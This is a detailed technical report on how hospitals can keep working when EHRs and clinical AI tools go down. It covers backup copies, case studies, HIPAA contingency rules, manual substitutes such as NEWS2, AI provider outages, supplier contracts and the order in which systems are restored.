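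For a ward, the age of the copy matters mainly because of what is missing from it. Suppose a ward with 24 patients gives 288 doses of medicine a day, or 12 an hour. This rate is invented. If *R* is the number of hours between refreshes and *t* is the number of hours since the failure, then on average

doses missing from the copy = 12 × (*R*/2 + *t*)

| Time since the EHR failed | Average age of the copy | Doses missing from it | Given before the failure | Given since the failure |
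|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 30 min | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 1 h 30 min | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 hours | 4 h 30 min | 54 | 6 | 48 |
| 8 hours | 8 h 30 min | 102 | 6 | 96 |
| 24 hours | 24 h 30 min | 294 | 6 | 288 |

The six doses given before the failure pose the greatest risk, even though they soon become a small part of the total. Nurses record later doses on paper charts, but they recorded these six only in the EHR. If a nurse gave a painkiller at 1:40 and the copy is from 1:00, a colleague who checks the copy will think the dose is still due.

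The ward can recover most of this information by acting quickly. As soon as somebody declares the outage, each nurse should write down every dose she gave in the past hour. In the worst case, that is about 12 doses, or three for each of four nurses. Reconstructing this record is much harder after a shift change, when the nurses who gave the doses have gone home.

Losses can also be well above the average during medicine rounds. If the ward gives a third of its daily doses between 8:00 and 8:55 and the EHR fails at 8:55, a copy from 8:00 lacks all 96 of those doses. Refreshing every 10 minutes would reduce the average age at failure to 5 minutes and the average loss to one dose. If that would overload the servers, the hospital could refresh the medicine records more often than the rest.

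Copies are often older than the schedule suggests. If an hourly copy takes 10 minutes to prepare, its average age at failure is 40 minutes instead of 30. If copying stopped at 6 p.m. and the EHR failed at 2 a.m., the copy is already 8 hours old when the outage begins. A late refresh should trigger an alarm to staff, since nobody looks at the backup on an ordinary day.

The screen should show the time of the copy on every page, next to the patient's name:

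> This READ-ONLY COPY shows records as of 1:00 a.m., Tuesday, March 3, and is now 2 hours 20 minutes old. Doses, orders and results entered after 1:00 a.m. are missing.

The exact time of the backup copy lets a nurse compare it with a paper chart, and the copy's age saves her a calculation. If the medicine list and the laboratory results refresh separately, each needs its own timestamp. The backup should also display "no doses recorded before 1:00 a.m." instead of "no doses given", which could be false. A printout should show only the time of the copy, since a printed age soon becomes wrong.

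Staff also need to know when they are looking at a backup. A backup that looks exactly like the EHR is easier to use but also easier to mistake for it. Elkind and colleagues show one downtime computer with a red keyboard and another with a red and black background labeled as a downtime computer.

### A planned 90-minute downtime in Seoul

In *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* (2024), Jo, Kim and colleagues describe how Severance Hospital in Seoul kept working while it replaced its servers. The hospital has 2,462 beds and built its own EHR. It scheduled the downtime for 2:00 a.m. on a Sunday in August 2023, when there were few operations and emergency patients.

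The hospital prepared an emergency query program for reading records and an emergency prescription system for ordering medicines and tests. The query program connected clinicians to a backup server that normally received regular copies of the live data. During the downtime the backup was read-only, so its records could not diverge from those on the main server. The prescription system ran inside Microsoft Teams, the hospital's messaging software, and stored its data in Microsoft's cloud. Doctors could place orders there, and nurses, pharmacists and laboratory staff could record what they had done.

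The downtime lasted about 90 minutes, with 1,936 inpatients in the hospital. The query program had 260 users and the prescription system had 282. The prescription system's users placed 22 prescriptions: 10 for medicines, 9 for laboratory tests and 3 for other examinations. On average, nurses confirmed a prescription after about 8 minutes, and the relevant department completed it less than 19 minutes after the doctor wrote it.

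Of the 93 users who answered a survey, 80 found the query program helpful and 83 the prescription system. Only 11 said they could always manage a prescription on paper without looking up how. That supports the decision to keep ordering electronic, since a tool that resembles the usual one takes less learning than a paper process users have forgotten.

Twenty-two prescriptions are too few to show how the system would perform on a weekday morning, and Jo and colleagues do not report an error rate. The hospital had also trained its staff and held practice runs, and someone loaded the latest patient list into the prescription system by hand just before the downtime. The software can fetch the list automatically at intervals. If a hospital doesn't use that function, a sudden failure would leave doctors with an old list.

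### An eight-hour failure in London

The intensive care record system at King's College Hospital in London failed without warning for eight hours. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues described the failure in an abstract for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019). The unit had a web offline chart, a read-only copy that staff could open on any networked computer if the main server failed. If the whole network failed, they could print the chart from designated computers connected to a printer.

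The actual failure fell between those two cases, with only parts of the network down. Staff therefore took longer to work out whether the network or the server was at fault. The patchy network also made the read-only data less reliable, and the unit switched to paper later than it should have. Meanwhile, the day shift handed over to the night shift, and knowledge of important patient details and events was lost. Earlier tests of the plan had missed many of these problems.

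A second abstract in the same collection, by Mehta, Sloss and colleagues, examines medication errors at the same hospital during an unscheduled downtime of its critical care system, probably the downtime described in the first abstract. Staff had copied prescriptions from the offline chart onto paper. The researchers later compared the paper charts of 47 patients with the electronic prescriptions and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy. Pharmacists had double-checked 68% of the paper charts.

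Six of the errors, involving five critical medicines, happened because the offline chart didn't show how often to give a drug, which led staff to leave drugs out or duplicate them. In another five cases, the scheduled time for a dose had already passed when staff wrote the paper chart, and nobody ordered a one-off dose to make up for it. Even a recent backup can therefore be unsafe if it leaves out one field. Hospitals should check that a nurse can write a complete medicine chart from the backup alone.

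Mehta and colleagues give no error rate for ordinary days, so the number of extra errors the downtime caused is unknown. Still, more than one error for every two patients is a strong reason to have a pharmacist check all the paper charts.

Neither hospital's experience shows how its backup would perform in a cyberattack. In Seoul, the network, the logins and Microsoft's cloud all worked, and the hospital controlled when the downtime began and ended. A hospital under attack might have to disconnect from the internet, which would cut off the prescription system. London's failure was unexpected, but it lasted hours instead of weeks, and the abstracts don't mention an attacker. During an attack, staff may have to switch off working computers because they can't tell which are infected. They may not be able to trust the read-only copy either, even if it opens normally.

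### Data that only the AI supplier holds

An AI-only outage leaves the EHR intact, but some information may never have reached it. An ambient scribe's supplier may hold the transcript of a visit and the unsigned draft note. An agent's supplier may hold the conversation in which Mrs. Hale said she was breathless lying down. If either supplier's systems fail, clinicians won't find that information in even a complete copy of the EHR.

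The best protection is to copy the information to storage the hospital controls as soon as the AI creates it.

| Data | Why clinicians need it during an outage | Where a copy should go |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's messages with patients | To learn what patients reported and what the agent told them | The EHR or a hospital archive, after every message |
| Unfiled draft notes | To avoid rewriting a visit from memory | A hospital folder for drafts, marked as unreviewed |
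| Transcripts and recordings | To check a draft, or replace one that was lost | A restricted hospital archive, until the clinician signs the note |

The agent's messages with patients are the most urgent records to keep within reach. A doctor can usually reconstruct a visit she conducted an hour ago, but no clinician was present for the agent's conversations. A nurse may also need the patient's exact words to check the handoff record.

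Copying everything puts privacy at risk. A recording may include remarks about a relative or an employer that a doctor would leave out of the note, and each extra copy could be stolen. Hospitals can reduce this risk by deleting the raw recording soon after the clinician signs the note. They should keep the agent's messages longer, because those are often the only account of what happened.

A draft note may contain an invented symptom or a wrong dose that the doctor would have caught. If the draft enters the read-only backup without a label, another clinician could treat it as finished.

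The contract should state how soon the supplier sends each kind of data, in what format, and how the hospital can get the rest if the supplier is down or goes out of business. A nurse can't use an export during an outage if only the supplier's software can open it. Hospitals should also ask how long the supplier keeps the data, since it could be deleted automatically during a long outage.

### Emergency access and privacy

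If a backup relies on the hospital's usual login service, staff can't use it when that service fails, so the backup needs separate accounts.

One shared password for the whole unit is easy to use under pressure, but the log won't show who opened which record. Elkind and colleagues advise avoiding generic passwords where possible. A hospital could instead store individual emergency accounts on the downtime computer and keep one shared login in a sealed envelope for temporary staff. Anyone who opened the envelope would write down their name, the time and the records they viewed.

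A limit like Scout's, which allows access only to clinicians who already treat the patient, can also shut out an on-call cardiologist who takes over from an agent and has never met its patients. Hospitals should give emergency access to every role listed in the function table and review its use afterward.

In the United States, the Security Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires procedures for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency (the compliance site myctrl.tools reproduces the clause in *§ 164.312(a)(2)(ii)*). HIPAA's Privacy Rule still applies in an emergency, as AAPC's *Put Patients First in an Emergency, But Don't Forget HIPAA Still Applies* points out, but it allows the sharing that care requires. A nurse can read a patient's medicine list to the doctor who takes over, but shouldn't leave printed summaries where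 visitors can read them. Numbering the pages and collecting them at the end of each shift makes it easier to notice if one is missing.

### What HIPAA requires

The Security Rule also requires contingency plans from hospitals and from their business associates, which are generally vendors and contractors that store or transmit patient data for them. An AI supplier that holds patients' messages for a hospital would normally be one. The rule lists five parts, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Largely Reported Addressing Requirements for EHR Contingency Plans* (2016):

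| Part of the plan | Status |
|---|---|
| Data backup | Required |
| Disaster recovery, to restore lost data | Required |
| Emergency mode operation | Required |
| Testing and revision | Addressable |
| Assessment of which applications and data are critical | Addressable |

An organization has some freedom to decide whether an "addressable" measure is reasonable and appropriate for it. The rule requires retrievable exact copies of the data but doesn't prescribe how to make them, so it has no equivalent of ONC's hourly refresh.

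A plan that meets the rule may still not help a nurse. In a 2018 newsletter, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes emergency mode operation as maintaining the critical functions that protect the security of health data. A hospital could keep its data secure throughout an outage and still have no medicine list on the ward.

In a 2015 survey by the inspector general, almost all hospitals said they had a written EHR contingency plan, and about two-thirds said their plan covered the four HIPAA requirements in the survey. Over half had experienced an unplanned EHR disruption, and about a quarter of those reported delays in patient care. Nobody checked the hospitals' answers, so the true share with adequate plans may have been lower. The survey also predates AI agents.

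In January 2025, HHS proposed stricter requirements in *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*. The best-known requirement for outages would be written procedures for restoring certain systems and data within 72 hours. According to Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027*, the proposal would also make the addressable measures mandatory and require yearly written verification that business associates have certain technical safeguards.

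None of this is in force. HHS received about 4,700 comments, and more than 100 hospital systems, provider organizations and industry associations asked it to withdraw the proposal because of the cost and short deadlines. TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates* reported that the official in charge said HHS had not decided which parts, if any, to adopt. HHS has since moved the proposal to its list of long-term actions, with a final decision expected in July 2027. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that this date is an estimate and that the existing rule still applies. The proposal was still pending in November 2026, when HHS published separate changes to the Privacy Rule, according to National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026).

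A 72-hour limit would pressure hospitals and suppliers to practice restoring their systems, but wards would still need their own copies of patient data. Clinicians need to know patients' allergies and last doses within the first hour, and ONC's minimum supply of paper forms would last only eight hours.

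## Replacing the decision support that is lost

A read-only backup shows clinicians the patient's data, but it doesn't calculate a risk score or warn about a dangerous dose. If the software that normally does this has stopped, clinicians can switch to different software, go back to a simpler method or ask an expert.

### Choosing a substitute for each function

A substitute has to support the decision, but doesn't have to do everything the software did. A deterioration model may calculate a risk score every few minutes, while the nurse only has to decide whether to call a doctor now. A few vital signs may be enough to decide that. If a chart summarizer like Scout fails, the clinician can read the chart, so the hospital may not need a substitute.

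The table compares six options. A paper order set is a preprinted form with the usual tests, drugs and doses for one condition, such as suspected sepsis.

| Substitute | Inputs | Speed | Accuracy | Staff time | Outages it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI provider | The same patient data, sent over the internet | Seconds | May be similar, but needs testing | Little | AI-only, if the providers don't share the part that failed |
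| Smaller model run in the hospital | The same patient data | Seconds | Often lower on unusual cases | Little on the ward, more for IT staff | AI-only, even without internet |
| Fixed rules in the EHR | A few coded readings or results | Seconds | Predictable, but misses anything outside the rule | Time to answer extra alerts | AI-only |
| Hand-calculated score | Bedside readings | Minutes | Depends on careful measuring and adding | Minutes per patient, every round | All five |
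| Paper order set | Diagnosis, weight, allergies, kidney function | Minutes | Good for typical patients | Time to fill in and check the form | All five |
| Pharmacist or specialist by phone | Whatever the caller can describe | Minutes, or longer in a queue | Often best for unusual patients | Two people per question | All five, if the phones work |

Switching to another provider's AI doesn't help when the fault is in the patient data. If the interface is sending old blood pressures, the second AI will receive them too, but a nurse can take a new reading with a cuff. Important functions therefore need two substitutes, one for when only the AI is down and one that staff can carry out on paper. Staff also need to know which substitute is in use, because each misses some patients the other would catch.

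### From a deterioration model to NEWS2

NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, is a natural substitute for a deterioration model. The Royal College of Physicians in London publishes it, and NHS hospitals use it routinely for adults, though not for pregnant patients. A nurse takes six measurements, notes whether the patient is on extra oxygen, and gives each item up to 3 points, with more points for readings further from normal.

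Suppose Thomas Reed, an invented patient aged 68, had bowel surgery two days ago.

| Item | His reading | Range on the chart | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 21–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 94–95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | Breathing air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse | 104 | 91–110 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.2°C | 38.1–39.0°C | 1 |
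| Total | | | 6 |

A patient needs an urgent review if the total score is 5 or 6, or if any single item scores 3. A total of 7 or more requires an emergency assessment. None of Mr. Reed's readings is alarming alone, but together they mean a doctor should see him soon.

Switching from the model to NEWS2 changes which patients get this attention. In the invented examples below, the model also uses laboratory results, earlier readings and the patient's history.

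| Patient | Model | NEWS2 | Reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Reed | Flagged | 6, flagged | None |
| Woman whose pulse rose from 62 to 88 overnight while her kidney results worsened | Flagged | 0, not flagged | NEWS2 ignores trends and laboratory results |
| Man with long-standing heart failure: systolic pressure 95, pulse 95, 21 breaths a minute | Not flagged | 5, flagged | These are his usual readings |
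| Woman who has just become confused | Not flagged | 3 on one item, flagged | Nobody had entered the confusion in the EHR |

The second patient is the most worrying, because a score of 0 looks reassuring. Before an outage, the hospital can score last year's patients both ways to find which kinds of patients only the model would have flagged. During an outage, nurses could then check those kinds of patients more often, whatever their score.

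NEWS2 is also slower to update, because a hand-calculated score changes only when a nurse takes new readings, while a model that reads wearable sensors can update its score continuously. With rounds every 4 hours, a patient who starts to deteriorate at a random moment waits 2 hours on average for the next round, and nearly 4 at worst. If a set of readings takes 5 minutes, four-hourly rounds for 24 patients take 12 hours of nursing time a day. Checking the six sickest patients hourly would add 9 hours. A ward that already does four-hourly rounds only has to add the scoring and the extra checks.

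Audits of paper early warning charts have found missing readings and wrong totals. Even a small error can change a patient's care. If the nurse guesses that Mr. Reed is taking 20 breaths a minute, he gets 0 points for breathing instead of 2. His total falls to 4, and he no longer qualifies for an urgent review.

Mistakes can also raise a score. NEWS2 has a separate oxygen scale for patients with certain lung diseases, whose target saturation is 88% to 92%. If such a patient has a saturation of 90%, a nurse who uses the ordinary scale will give 3 points instead of 0 and call a doctor unnecessarily.

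The medication errors at King's College Hospital came from copying prescriptions, not from scoring, but they show that staff can make mistakes when they do unfamiliar paperwork under pressure. A ward could have a second nurse recheck totals of 3 and 4, where a small mistake is most likely to make staff miss an urgent case.

### Drug interactions and doses

In an AI-only outage, the EHR's built-in drug interaction alerts usually keep working. If the EHR is down too, someone has to check for interactions by hand. A patient on 10 medicines has 45 possible pairs, which is too many for a busy doctor to look up. An eleventh medicine adds only 10, so checking each new prescription against the existing list is more practical.

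Pan and colleagues propose that a clinician review any drug-interaction or kidney-dose warning from AI, with a pharmacist's help where relevant. The reviewer checks the medication history, the trend in laboratory results and any reasons to avoid the drug. Without the AI, a pharmacist can do the same review but has to find the problems first. If a hospital writes 60 new prescriptions an hour and each check takes 3 minutes, checking all of them would occupy three pharmacists full time. If a quarter of the prescriptions involve high-risk drugs such as insulin, blood thinners and chemotherapy, one pharmacist could check those in 45 minutes of each hour.

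For drugs that leave the body through the kidneys, clinicians can estimate kidney function with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which needs only a calculator:

clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women

With a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg has a creatinine clearance of about 30 mL/min, while a 40-year-old man who weighs 80 kg has a clearance of about 79 mL/min. A doctor who looked only at the creatinine could easily give the woman a dose suited to the man.

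Clinicians need to use judgment even when the calculation is correct. They halve the usual treatment dose of the blood thinner enoxaparin when clearance is below 30. If the woman weighed 59 kg, her result would be 29.9, so an old or estimated weight could double or halve her dose. A pharmacist would recognize her as a borderline case and might ask to have her weighed again.

### Whether a second AI provider solves the problem

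Many IT departments would rather connect a second AI provider as a backup than ask nurses to add up scores by hand. Simple arithmetic makes a second provider look like an excellent solution.

A service with 99.5% availability is down for 0.5% of the 8,760 hours in a year, or 43.8 hours. If two such services fail independently, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.000025, which comes to about 13 minutes a year.

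Now suppose that 10% of each service's downtime has a shared cause, such as a failure at a data center they both use. Both services are then down together for 4.38 hours a year. Separate causes take each service down another 0.45% of the time, and those outages overlap by chance for 0.0045² × 8,760 hours, or about 11 minutes a year. The total is about 4.6 hours a year with neither service, 21 times as long as with independent failures.

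If *u* is the share of time each service is down and *s* is the share of that downtime with a common cause, then

hours a year with both down = 8,760 × (*su* + ((1 − *s*)*u*)²)

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Both services down, per year |
|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 25% | 11 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours |

The formula assumes that the two services are equally reliable and that the hospital switches between them instantly and without error. If the switch fails a tenth of the time, those failures alone leave the hospital without AI for about 4.4 hours a year.

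It also leaves out the other systems the tool depends on. If the hospital's network, login service, EHR and interface each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, they add about 35 hours of downtime a year that no AI provider can fix. Clinicians would then be without the tool for about 79 hours a year with one provider, 35 with two that fail independently, and 40 if the two share 10% of their downtime. A second provider is well worth having because it roughly halves the downtime, but the ward still needs its paper charts for the remaining hours.

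### Outages at AI providers

On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at once. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives a start time of about 6:30 a.m. Pacific for all three, but the providers' own records are more precise. Two monitoring sites copied the status updates. Anthropic's are in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), and OpenAI's are in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) gives the times for Grok, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports the companies' explanations.

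| Service | Start (Pacific time) | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | First notice at 6:26 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 | About 10:00 | An outage at its data center in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 7:43 | Routing fixed at 8:17, incident closed at 9:55 | A routing error |

The records therefore show that the problems overlapped, though OpenAI's began more than an hour after the others. ITPro also gives 9:15 as the end of OpenAI's incident, while the status updates give 9:55. Users of Google's Gemini reported trouble as well, but Google had not confirmed a widespread outage, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

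Claude and OpenAI's products had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes, and for up to 93 minutes if OpenAI's problems continued after the routing fix. Two independent services, each available 99.5% of the time, would take two and a half to seven years to accumulate that much simultaneous downtime.

That doesn't prove a common cause. Suppose each service has 20 outages a year, each lasting 2.2 hours. If they fail independently at random times, any given pair will be down together about once every five years, and all three about once in 670 years. Real coincidences are more common than this because outages aren't spread evenly over the year. Heavy use and software changes, for example, tend to come in working hours.

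Claude and Grok may well have had the same problem. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and SpaceXAI apologized to unnamed "compute partners" after the outage. If the two outages did share a cause, only the overlap with OpenAI's outage has to be a coincidence. No company has confirmed a link, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* treats the question as open.

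A hospital's backup AI provider could be at its busiest just when the hospital needs it, because people locked out of one service may rush to those still running. When ChatGPT and Claude were both down in June 2024, the search service Perplexity ran out of capacity after a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). ITPro reported that some users suggested people locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT in the same way, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't support this.

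None of these accounts mentions an effect on a hospital, and some hospital tools may have been unaffected. Hospital software usually reaches a model through an API, a connection for other programs, rather than through a chatbot's website. Claude's API was affected, but OpenAI's notice listed 15 ChatGPT and four Codex components, according to NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Down*, so software that used OpenAI's API may have worked throughout. By 8:25, Anthropic's trouble had narrowed to two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so a hospital that had tested another Claude model could have switched to it without changing providers.

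Other outages did reach OpenAI's API. On March 4, 2026, an internal scheduling system ran a large batch of delayed actions at once, which reduced capacity for about 30 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI attributed another outage to an incompatible configuration update, which disrupted logins and other functions. Both faults were inside OpenAI, so a second provider would probably have been unaffected.

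OpenAI (2026) traced its July 23, 2026, outage to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure company. Service recovered after about three and a half hours, but the company's automatic defenses against attacks then disrupted it again. The whole episode lasted 6 hours and 42 minutes. A backup AI provider that relied on the same company in the same region might have failed too.

### When a provider withdraws a model

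Model retirements are easier to plan for than outages, but the amount of notice varies. In June 2025, Anthropic gave developers about six months' notice that it would retire Claude 3 Opus in January 2026. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which left any doctor using it there 15 days to find an alternative. The model stayed available through the API at the time.

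If a hospital needs 12 weeks to test a new model and its supplier gives 60 days' notice before retiring the current one, the hospital will have no approved model for at least 24 days unless it has already tested a replacement. In an emergency suspension, it may get no notice.

Replacing a model with its successor can also change how the tool behaves. A newer model may be better on average but write shorter summaries that leave out allergies, so the hospital needs to test it as it would any other substitute.

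### Why an untested substitute can be worse than none

Switching on an untested backup model can be more dangerous than having no model if staff relax because they think it is monitoring patients. In a hypothetical example, five of a hospital's 100 patients start to deteriorate overnight. Nurses who know that the AI is off check everyone more often and find four of the five. If the hospital instead switches on an untested model, the nurses go back to their usual checks. The model flags three of the five, so two sick patients go unnoticed instead of one. It also flags 20 patients who are well, and checking them at 10 minutes each takes more than three hours of nursing time.

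Two good models can disagree. A risk score threshold of 0.3 may flag the sickest 5% of patients with one model and the sickest 15% with another, so a hospital that keeps its old threshold when it switches models could triple its alerts. With language models, small differences in wording can also change the answers, and instructions written for one model may work badly with another.

*Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* (Chang, 2026) describes two large randomized trials, each testing a different AI product that helps fertility clinics choose embryos. One trial, with 442 participants, showed that its product was non-inferior, meaning no more than a preset amount worse than the comparison. The other, with 1,066 participants, failed to show this. The trials did not compare the products with each other, and the successful one had not yet been peer reviewed.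 Still, Chang concludes that clinics should evaluate each product separately.

Performance also depends on the patients. Chang reports that one measure of how well AI ranks embryos rose from 0.596 for women under 35 to 0.768 for those aged 43 or over (0.5 is no better than chance). A hospital that tested a substitute on one group of patients would learn little about how it performs on another.

The hospital can test a substitute on past cases without showing the results to clinicians. If the substitute flags all 60 patients known to have deteriorated, the hospital can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such patients. A substitute that missed 5% would have only a 4.6% chance of flagging all 60 (0.95^60). One or two misses would make that conclusion much weaker. The hospital also has to count false alarms, since a substitute that flags everyone would pass this test.

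A new model may need less testing where clinicians check all of its output. A doctor who reads a drafted note before signing it can catch many of the model's mistakes, although she may not notice what it left out. Pan and colleagues recommend tighter physician control when a model is used outside the conditions it was validated for. By that standard, an untested model might be used to draft notes during an outage, but it shouldn't be used to set the order in which a nurse sees patients.

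### What supplier contracts should cover

How long an outage an uptime target allows depends on the period over which the contract measures it. At 99.5% a year, a supplier could be down for 43 hours in a row and still meet its target. At 99.5% a month, the limit is 3.6 hours in a 30-day month, so an outage as long as OpenAI's on July 23 would exceed it. The contract should also limit the length of any single outage, based on the longest tolerable interruption to the function the service supports.

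It also needs a definition of downtime. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records a July outage in which some users had errors over 3 hours and 45 minutes, mostly in the first hour. A supplier could count that as almost no downtime because many requests succeeded. A hospital could ask the supplier to count every five-minute period in which more than 5% of the hospital's requests fail or take too long, measured using the hospital's own test patients.

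For planned retirements, the supplier should give more notice than the hospital needs to test and introduce a replacement. For emergency withdrawals, the supplier should phone a named on-call person immediately, since an email might go unread until morning. The supplier should also say whether earlier output may have been wrong, because clinicians may need to review patients who have already been treated.

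Version changes need similar terms. The supplier should keep the hospital on a fixed version until the hospital approves a new one, and run both versions side by side during testing. It should disclose changes to the model, its instructions and the alert thresholds. The hospital should be able to return to the old version if the new one causes problems, although this is possible only while the model provider still offers the old version.

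Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that businesses should identify everything they depend on, including the infrastructure their AI providers use. A hospital's contract can require the supplier to name its model provider, cloud host and main data centers, and to report when any of them changes. Otherwise the hospital could buy products from two companies and find out during an outage that both use the same model. The contract with a backup provider should reserve enough capacity for an emergency, and its privacy terms must be in place before the provider receives any patient data.

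A small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get all of this, and its supplier may be unable to promise more than its own model provider does. If a supplier offers 99.9% uptime but depends on a single model with 99.5%, the hospital should ask what the supplier will use during the extra 35 hours a year that the model could be down, because a refund won't help a nurse decide whether to call a doctor.

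## Restoring the record and returning work to the AI

When an AI supplier reports that its model is running again, the hospital still has to hand the work back from clinicians to the software, and this second handoff has its own hazards. Paper charts and the EHR now record different events. Messages held during the outage may all arrive within a minute. An agent may also resume from the patient data it saved before it failed, and may work through its old task list without the check for changes that a nurse would make after a night off.

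The Massachusetts General Hospital Center for Disaster Medicine's toolkit *Hospital Preparedness for Unplanned Information Technology Downtime Events* (2018) warns that recovery from an IT outage, unlike recovery from many other disasters, can be especially risky for patients. In one of its examples, the restored system still shows a medicine as pending although the paper chart records that the patient has had it.

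### How one dose becomes two

Suppose the EHR fails at 9:00 p.m., along with the AI agent that tracks which doses are due on a surgical ward and reminds nurses about late ones. Mr. Reed, who is recovering from bowel surgery, is due 40 mg of the blood thinner enoxaparin at 10:00.

| Time | On the ward | Paper chart | EHR and agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:55 p.m. | The agent saves its task list | Not in use | Due at 10:00 |
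| 10:05 p.m. | The evening nurse gives the dose | Given at 10:05 | Down |
| 11:00 p.m. | The night nurse takes over | Given at 10:05 | Down |
| 2:00 a.m. | Both systems restart | Given at 10:05 | 4 hours overdue |
| 2:05 a.m. | The agent sends the night nurse a reminder | Given at 10:05 | 4 hours overdue |

The night nurse checks the reminder against the EHR, which also lists the dose as overdue. The agent gets its list from the EHR, where nobody has entered the evening dose, so the match doesn't show that the dose was missed. If she gives the dose again, Mr. Reed will have had 80 mg in about four hours, two days after an operation, and he could bleed.

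Barcode scanning probably wouldn't stop her, because the drug, the patient and the order are all correct. The order number that prevents duplicate orders wouldn't help either, since there is only one order. Staff can prevent this error by giving medicines from the paper chart until someone has copied every dose from it into the patient's record and marked the record as reconciled. Until then, the agent should send no reminders about that patient.

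Whoever enters a dose must record the time the nurse gave it. If a painkiller given at 10:05 p.m. is recorded as given at 2:10 a.m., the agent may delay the next dose by about four hours.

Mr. Reed's dose would be one of many at risk. A ward that gives 12 doses an hour would give about 60 in a five-hour outage, and all of them could look overdue at 2:00 a.m.

### The order of restoration

| Step | Why it comes at this point |
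|---|---|
| 1. Confirm system integrity | Otherwise staff enter good data into a faulty or infected system |
| 2. Restart the interfaces | Staff can't tell which results are missing until the waiting ones arrive |
| 3. Reconcile temporary patient identities | Otherwise orders and doses go into the wrong record |
| 4. Enter paper orders and doses | The EHR has to show what happened before anyone relies on it |
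| 5. Check the agent's unconfirmed actions | Staff now have a complete record to compare them with |
| 6. Let the AI read | It replaces its old data before anyone sees its output |
| 7. Let the AI advise | Clinicians can catch a mistake before it affects a patient |
| 8. Let the AI act | Its mistakes can now reach patients directly |

Guidance on EHR outages supports the first four steps. The other four apply the same reasoning to AI and aren't based on studies of real outages. After an AI-only outage, staff can skip the temporary identities and most of the paper records, because the EHR was running throughout.

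**System integrity.** After a simple crash, IT staff check that the right version is running with the right settings, because an agent restored from an old backup might have last month's instructions or alert thresholds. Recovering from an attack takes much more work. *When all computers shut down* describes an Israeli hospital hit by ransomware, where IT staff and national experts built a new network, disconnected from the internet, and installed every system from scratch. They scanned the old data for malware, and staff could use a restored database only after it had been approved.

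Connections to other organizations may take longer to restore. ASPR TRACIE's *Information Technology Failures/Cyber Incidents*, a US government guidebook, says independent testing is usually necessary before a hospital reconnects to outside companies for purchasing and billing, which can take days to weeks. A cloud AI supplier might ask for the same testing, so its agent could return long after the EHR.

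Different systems can also come back months apart. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* reports that after the cyberattack on Ireland's health service, radiotherapy staff waited several weeks for email, four months for consistent access to the imaging archive and five months for remote access. An agent that uses scans should therefore stay off until the imaging archive works, even if the EHR is back.

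**Interfaces.** While a system is down, messages for it wait in a temporary store called a buffer. *Contingency Planning* advises hospitals to make sure every buffer is empty before they stop or restart a system, because a badly handled restart can lose or corrupt data in transit without warning. Staff should deliver the waiting messages or save them for review, since deleting them could lose a test result. Buffers also need enough room for the messages that build up during an outage. A laboratory that produces 40 results an hour would have 200 waiting after five hours.

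Test results delayed by an outage can mislead an AI agent when they arrive all at once. Suppose a patient's potassium was low at 10 p.m., the laboratory phoned the ward, and a doctor treated it. A new test at 1 a.m. was normal. Both results reach the agent at 2 a.m. If it handles messages one at a time, it may prepare an order for more potassium before it reads the normal result. It should load the whole backlog and sort it by when staff took each sample before deciding what needs doing.

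A woman who arrived unconscious during the outage may have been registered as temporary patient 118. Until staff merge that record with her permanent one, her penicillin allergy and tonight's prescriptions are in separate records. Merging her record with that of a different patient of the same name would be worse, so staff should match at least the date of birth and one other detail.

A correct record number doesn't guarantee that the results belong to the patient. AMC PSO's *Patient Safety Guidance for Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2017), consensus advice from a patient safety organization for academic hospitals, describes a planned downtime in which the laboratory reported results for the wrong patient. Staff had labeled the transport bag but not the tubes inside it. A nurse caught the error only because he knew his patient hadn't had blood drawn.

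AMC PSO suggests restoring the pharmacy and laboratory systems before order entry. Otherwise, doctors could send orders that nobody is ready to receive. AMC PSO also advises checking the medication record and laboratory values before clinicians can see them.

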